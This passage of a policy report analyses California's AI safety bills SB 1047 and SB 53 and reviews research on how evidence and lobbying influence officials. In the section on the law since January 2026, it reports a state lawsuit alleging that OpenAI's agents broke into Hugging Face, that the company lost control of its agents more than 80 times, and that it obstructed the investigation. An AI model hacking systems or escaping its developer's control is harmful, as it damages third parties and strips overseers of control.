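In early September 2025 Wiener weakened the bill again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and gave the reason plainly: "to address opposition concerns". They included:

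- removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- excluding contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limiting some types of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm;
- keeping assessments of models that companies use internally out of public view.

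The experts had favoured outside evaluation and suggested considering protection for contractors, so some of these changes moved the bill away from their advice. Anthropic supported the amended bill. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

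### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The vote on SB 1047 was almost the same. Legislators had been willing to pass that stronger bill, so the main question is why Newsom changed his mind.

Newsom probably cared more about the cost to companies than his veto message on SB 1047 implied, and SB 53 would cost them much less. It has no ban on release, no compulsory shutdown system and no audits, and its fines are trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. His stated objections to SB 1047 do not explain well why he signed SB 53. He had criticised the earlier bill for covering only the largest models and ignoring how people used them, but SB 53 does both, and its revenue threshold makes the main duties apply even more narrowly.

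The expert group also made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill. He had asked for a law based on science, and Wiener could now show him a bill that quoted Newsom's own experts, which would have been awkward to veto. But the group's report took no position on any bill, so it was not a recommendation to sign this one. Its authority helped most with the parts of the bill that companies could accept, and it was not enough to keep the audits in the bill.

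Companies' changes of position are harder to treat as a separate cause. Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to full support for SB 53, but the two bills were different. Companies had also promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring every large developer to publish one mainly burdened those that had not kept the promise. A California State Senate press release described SB 53 as turning these voluntary commitments into law.

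Wiener had predicted some of this on the day of the veto. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he claimed that the argument over SB 1047 had forced the major laboratories to be specific about their safeguards. He had an interest in saying so, and the Seoul promises also gave companies a reason to publish details. The SB 1047 campaign's effect on legislation is easier to show, because SB 53 reuses much of the earlier bill and Newsom would not have appointed the working group without a bill to veto.

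The weaker bill therefore best explains the signature, and the expert report served as a useful justification for signing. The comparison is unusually good because the author, the governor and the subject stayed the same. However, the bill, the evidence and the federal government's position all changed within the same year, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if Wiener had dropped the audits and fines without any expert report.

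### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000, according to their disclosures. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. These figures leave out lobbying of the California legislature. California's own filings show which bills a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so nobody can calculate from them what either side spent on SB 1047 or SB 53.

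Much larger sums went into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted a single, light set of national rules and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta put $20 million into a separate committee for California's state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

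This money could not have had much effect on SB 53, since Leading the Future started only a month before Newsom signed the bill. It may affect later laws more, because politicians in other states now know that supporting AI regulation can bring them well-funded opponents.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress was still debating the ban when the working group published its final report (Fisher Phillips, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*). The California Governor's office (2025) presented the report as an answer to Donald Trump's bill, which it described as "gutting laws" against scams and AI-generated child pornography. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and Wiener added the developer rules to SB 53 soon afterwards.

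The fight in Washington gave Newsom another reason to sign, because a state law on AI had become a way to oppose Trump. His signing statement presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress.

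SB 53 already included provisions for federal action. The law does not apply where federal law overrides it. California's emergency office can also accept a federal reporting system in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Companies would then not have to report the same incident twice, which was one of the experts' concerns about separate state and federal rules.

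### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies do. In February the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

The incident reports are much harder to judge because they are confidential. The emergency office must produce anonymized summaries from January 2027. Until the first one appears, the public cannot tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

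California's largest case against an AI company relies on laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and later attacks by its agents. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta could still use SB 53 in the case because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, but neither of the laws he cites depends on SB 53.

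Bonta accuses OpenAI of making misleading safety claims and ignoring its internal policies. SB 53 seems to cover this conduct, since it forbids large developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or to break their own safety frameworks, but it offers only fines for those violations. A public nuisance claim lets him ask a court to make OpenAI remove the danger. SB 1047 would have let him seek court orders under the AI law itself.

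OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, a company could have had to report a critical failure of its controls before anyone was hurt, if the failure increased the risk of critical harm.

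Bonta's office therefore had to use subpoenas to find out what had happened. OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court has yet to rule on these allegations. If they are true, the reporting system did not give the state the information it needed about the most serious AI incident since the law took effect.

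### SB 53 under the four tests

Newsom signed SB 53 ten months before the break-in, when no AI emergency was under way, so the law passes the first test. Legislators acted on forecasts, laboratory tests and the companies' own warnings.

The law is binding except for its provision on CalCompute, the public computing centre, which depends on money that the legislature has to approve separately. The attorney general can seek fines for violations.

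It is too early to apply the third test to SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year. Newsom cannot run for a third term and leaves office in January 2027, so the law's first change of governor is close, but Congress or the federal courts may be a greater threat to it.

On the fourth test, the copied sentences are unusually direct evidence that legislators used expert advice. The advice had limited influence, though, since legislators removed outside evaluation from the experts' sentence. The main duties came from the earlier bill, which AI safety groups had sponsored, so those groups deserve more credit for the law's content than the working group does.

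## Experiments and statistics on whether evidence and lobbying move officials

The history of one law, such as California's SB 53, cannot show what politicians would have done without the experts. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing large numbers of scientific papers, officials or companies, or by giving evidence to randomly chosen officials and not to others. These methods depend much less on what participants remember about who influenced whom. But most of these studies cover everyday policies such as tax collection, and several count citations, which are easier to observe than decisions.

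### Which scientists international bodies cite

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, linked 230,737 scientific papers to the policy documents that cited them between 2015 and 2023. The documents came from intergovernmental bodies such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the IPCC. These bodies directly cited only 0.71 per cent of all papers published since 2015.

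The researchers sorted the cited papers into 23 fields and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. They then counted how many of each field's most-cited authors were needed to account for 30 per cent of its cited work. In climate modelling the number was 258, or 0.62 per cent of the field's cited authors. In data science and AI it was 3.5 per cent, so influence was more spread out. The leading climate modellers often wrote papers together, and 97 of the 258 had worked on IPCC reports, whereas the leading AI authors had no such core group. But the AI category was broad, and the data stop in 2023, before any of the international AI panels had reported, so the result may not apply to experts on catastrophic AI risk today.

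To check whether leading climate modellers simply choose subjects that interest governments, the researchers paired 2,450 of the modellers' papers with papers by other scientists on almost the same subject. They used software to match the abstracts, and the two papers in a pair had to appear within a year of each other and have no authors in common. Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the modellers' papers and 28.1 per cent of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap.

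The comparison is partly circular, because the leading scientists were defined by how often policy documents cited them. Some of the papers in the matched pairs probably helped put their authors in the leading group. Papers on the same subject can also differ in quality. IPCC reports count as policy documents, so a scientist who writes an IPCC chapter and cites their own work in it may appear more influential.

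Even a perfect comparison would not show that policy changed, because governments can ignore a report that cites a paper. Asatani and colleagues acknowledge that their data also exclude informal conversations.

The evidence that past policy citations predict future ones is less circular. A paper had a more than 10 per cent chance of being cited in policy if one of its authors already had eight or more policy-cited papers. This may partly reflect better or more relevant research, but it suggests that an unknown scientist with a new warning starts at a disadvantage.

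### Who supplies evidence to American regulators

American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After removing very short comments and mass mailings, they had 2,664 left and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

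In these comments, companies cited less than any other kind of organisation, although critics of the AI industry often worry that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical information. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that a business cited in a comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |
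| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, though they often represent the same companies. About 42 per cent of citations to research articles were to preprints, papers released before peer review. More than half of the commenters cited work from their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of these citations.

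Tran and colleagues use Pielke's categories to describe civil society groups as honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of source. That conclusion is too strong, because a campaign group can cite fifty papers that all support one policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured. A company whose comment cites few sources may still have considerable influence, since companies can also lobby officials and testify to Congress.

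The researchers could not measure whether the comments changed anything, partly because many of the proposals had not led to a rule. They summarise a study by Alexander Love (2026) that examined this question for 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. It found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, because a record of having considered the arguments makes a rule easier to defend in court. Experts whose comments are cited in an agency's final document would therefore need to check whether the rule changed.

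*When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. These percentages are not directly comparable with Love's, because Love counted citations rather than issues.

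The parties also draw on different research. Tran and colleagues cite a study of congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5 per cent of the scientific papers were cited by both sides. Good evidence may therefore never reach half of the politicians who need to act on it.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Field experiments can measure decisions more directly. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor presented trials showing that reminder letters led more people to pay their taxes, and gave each mayor a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders.

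About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. They tended to be younger and better educated, which would have skewed a direct comparison with the rest, so the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and scaled up the difference to account for those who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points; among uninvited mayors, 31.7 per cent used them. The average increase across all invited mayors was therefore only about four points.

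The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The session probably had some effect, but it could have been small. Finance staff's answers gave almost the same estimate as the mayors' answers, so the mayors were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of research on early childhood programmes. Officials could buy the results with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, about three quarters changed their estimates of how well such a programme would work. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than they should have according to statistical theory.

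The two experiments are good evidence that politicians can be interested in research and act on it when someone brings it to them. But reminder letters are an easy policy to accept because they are cheap, cause little political controversy and raise money for the municipality. A minister who has to restrict a powerful industry faces a much harder choice. The mayors also heard about the letters at an event run by an organisation they trusted, and the researchers could not rule out that a simple recommendation, without any evidence, would have worked just as well.

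### A trial in the US Congress

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested whether closer contact with researchers changes what legislators do. In 2019 they randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to a programme on child and family policy or to a comparison group. Staff asked each programme office what it needed to know, then arranged meetings with researchers in that field. The comparison offices received only publicly available research material.

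Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills and resolutions on children and families, of which 108 mentioned research. About 23 per cent more offices in the programme than in the comparison group introduced at least one of these. Staff in the programme also rated research 7 per cent more highly as a way of understanding issues, but no more highly as a direct guide to policy decisions.

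The definition of research language was broad enough to include calls for new studies. The trial therefore measured whether bills mentioned research, not whether research improved them or whether Congress passed them. The researchers also ran the programme they were evaluating. In a later trial, several of them tested a way of communicating with state legislators (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). They measured legislators' use of research in public discourse, not in decisions.

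The congressional trial also included 226 researchers. Those in the comparison group had significantly less contact with policymakers as the trial went on, while those in the programme largely maintained theirs. Part of the difficulty may therefore be that experts give up, and organisations that arrange meetings for them can help.

### Why cities ignore their own trials

Governments do not always use evidence, even when they have produced it themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with the public. The cities later adopted a tested version from only 27 per cent of the trials. British ministers accepted a similar share of the Climate Change Committee's recommendations, though most of those involved much larger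 changes than rewording a letter.

Stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, quotes the paper's finding that cities adopted 25 per cent of the changes that had appeared to make results worse, almost the same as the overall rate. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had tested the change on a letter or message that it already sent.

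DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that the main cause of this pattern was probably organisational inertia. Staff who send a letter every year can easily use a better version, but a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it. Cost is another possible reason, since a new letter needs a budget for printing and postage, but an earlier version of the paper found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Experts and practitioners who predicted the results for the researchers had expected evidence to matter more.

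The cities did not randomly choose which trials would use existing letters, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the pattern. Still, the finding fits the history of the Montreal Protocol, whose scheduled reviews gave the technical panels regular chances to propose tighter limits. Experts may do better by improving a process that officials already run than by asking them to start a new one.

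### Lobbying and the failed American climate bill

The effect of money on policy is surprisingly hard to detect. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues randomly selected 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, then checked what the government had done over about four years. On most issues policy did not change, and the side with more resources did not reliably win. Defenders of existing policy had a strong advantage. But existing policy may reflect earlier victories by wealthy groups, so the study does not show that money is unimportant.

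The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied one bill, Waxman–Markey, in much more detail. It would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode calculated that this lobbying reduced the bill's chances by 13 percentage points.

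Their method, which emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes in outline, had five steps:

1. People could bet on the bill in a prediction market, and the price gave a running estimate of its chances.
2. The researchers compared changes in that price with changes in companies' share prices. Suppose the bill's chances rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell by 0.5 per cent for no other apparent reason. This would imply that the bill, if it became law, would cost the company about 5 per cent of its value.
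3. They matched each company's expected gain or loss with its spending on lobbying, using congressional records from mid-2009 to the end of 2010.
4. They put these figures into a mathematical model of a lobbying contest. In such a model, a company keeps spending until another dollar would change the bill's chances by too little to be worth a dollar to it. The amount a company spends, compared with what it has at stake, therefore indicates how effective its lobbying is.
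5. They used the model to work out the bill's chances without any lobbying. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* puts these at 55 per cent, compared with 42 per cent with lobbying.

The researchers then multiplied the 13-point difference by the value of the climate damage the bill would have prevented. This gave an expected cost to society of $60 billion, which implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

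An earlier paper, Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, supports the second step. Meng estimated from the same kind of data that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. Companies in carbon-intensive sectors would have lost more, while sectors entitled to free permits would have done better. This pattern suggests that investors were responding to the details of the bill.

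Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more in total than those that expected to lose, but their lobbying was less effective. General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric were among the high spenders that stood to gain, according to DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019). This fits Baumgartner's finding that defending existing policy is easier than changing it. Experts who want a new law need more than equal resources, and may do better with a bill that gives likely opponents less to lose. Meng and Rode suggest that small changes to a carbon market's design could make it more politically acceptable.

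The 13-point figure depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill without lobbying. The model assumes that betting prices reflected the bill's real chances and that companies had a good idea of what their lobbying would achieve. The method works only for companies with a share price, so it cannot measure the effect of a scientist's testimony or an NGO's campaign. DeSmog cites another researcher's finding that fossil-fuel, transport and utility companies spent far more on climate lobbying than environmental groups did.

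### What officials say about catastrophic risk

Few researchers have asked officials directly about catastrophic risk. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020, all of whom worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, while others worked for NGOs or companies. The researchers found them through trusted contacts and personal recommendations. A sample this small, chosen this way, cannot show how common a view is, and the interviewees' accounts of their own influence have the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

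The interviewees generally doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 began, a senior expert who advised governments predicted that this would happen with pandemics: "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious".

They gave several reasons for the lack of action. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that seem unpredictable. Finance ministries ask what return they will get from "preparedness", which has no standard definition in budgeting. International civil servants focus on their member states' instructions, the news and competition with other agencies. A former government researcher blamed a lack of time and compared legislators to single parents with three jobs.

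Competition between countries was another obstacle. One NGO director pointed out that a country with strict rules may drive companies elsewhere. A health security expert thought the governments of countries that produce medical supplies would have to put their own citizens first in a crisis, whatever international agreements they had signed.

Interviewees disagreed about how to describe the danger. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like existing policy. Another hoped that generals would take the term "global catastrophic risk" seriously within a few years. Nathan and Hyams think familiar language is more likely to persuade officials, but that the stronger term may win more public support.

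They separate dangers that officials neglect for lack of time from those that governments avoid because action would conflict with powerful interests. A well-placed individual can sometimes overcome neglect. One interviewee claimed that helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive led to significant spending on research into the ethics of one such risk. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

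Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve with information. The Brazilian experiment suggests that information can help when officials have overlooked a useful policy, but it provides no evidence that information would have overcome companies' opposition to the American climate bill.

### Rare risks without feedback

A city can test two versions of a tax reminder letter on thousands of residents, and its mayor can see within a year or two whether the letters bring in more tax. Governments have no comparable way to test a plan for a rare catastrophe. If the catastrophe does not happen, officials may never know whether the plan prevented it or the danger was small, and if it does happen, they learn too late whether the plan was adequate.

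None of the experiments measured how officials respond to evidence about catastrophic technology risks. Officials might pay less attention to such evidence because they will probably never see any benefit from acting on it. They might also rely more on experts, as Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts, because they cannot check the advice against experience.

The experiments were also short. Hjort and colleagues followed the mayors for up to two years, and Crowley and colleagues counted bills for six months. Neither study could show whether a policy would survive a change of government or last ten years.

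Major policies on catastrophic risk are too few for good statistics, and researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, so they have to compare a handful of cases. Andresen and colleagues concluded from six environmental agreements that the design of a scientific committee can make a difference but is seldom decisive. With so few cases, they could not separate the effect of a committee's design from all the political differences between the agreements.

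A group like ControlAI could test whether its briefings lead to political action. It could randomly choose which politicians to approach first, then compare their parliamentary questions, speeches and votes with those of politicians it had not yet approached. ControlAI's figures on signatures include no such comparison, so nobody knows how much its meetings changed what politicians did in Parliament. Such a trial could not show whether the resulting policy would prevent a catastrophe.
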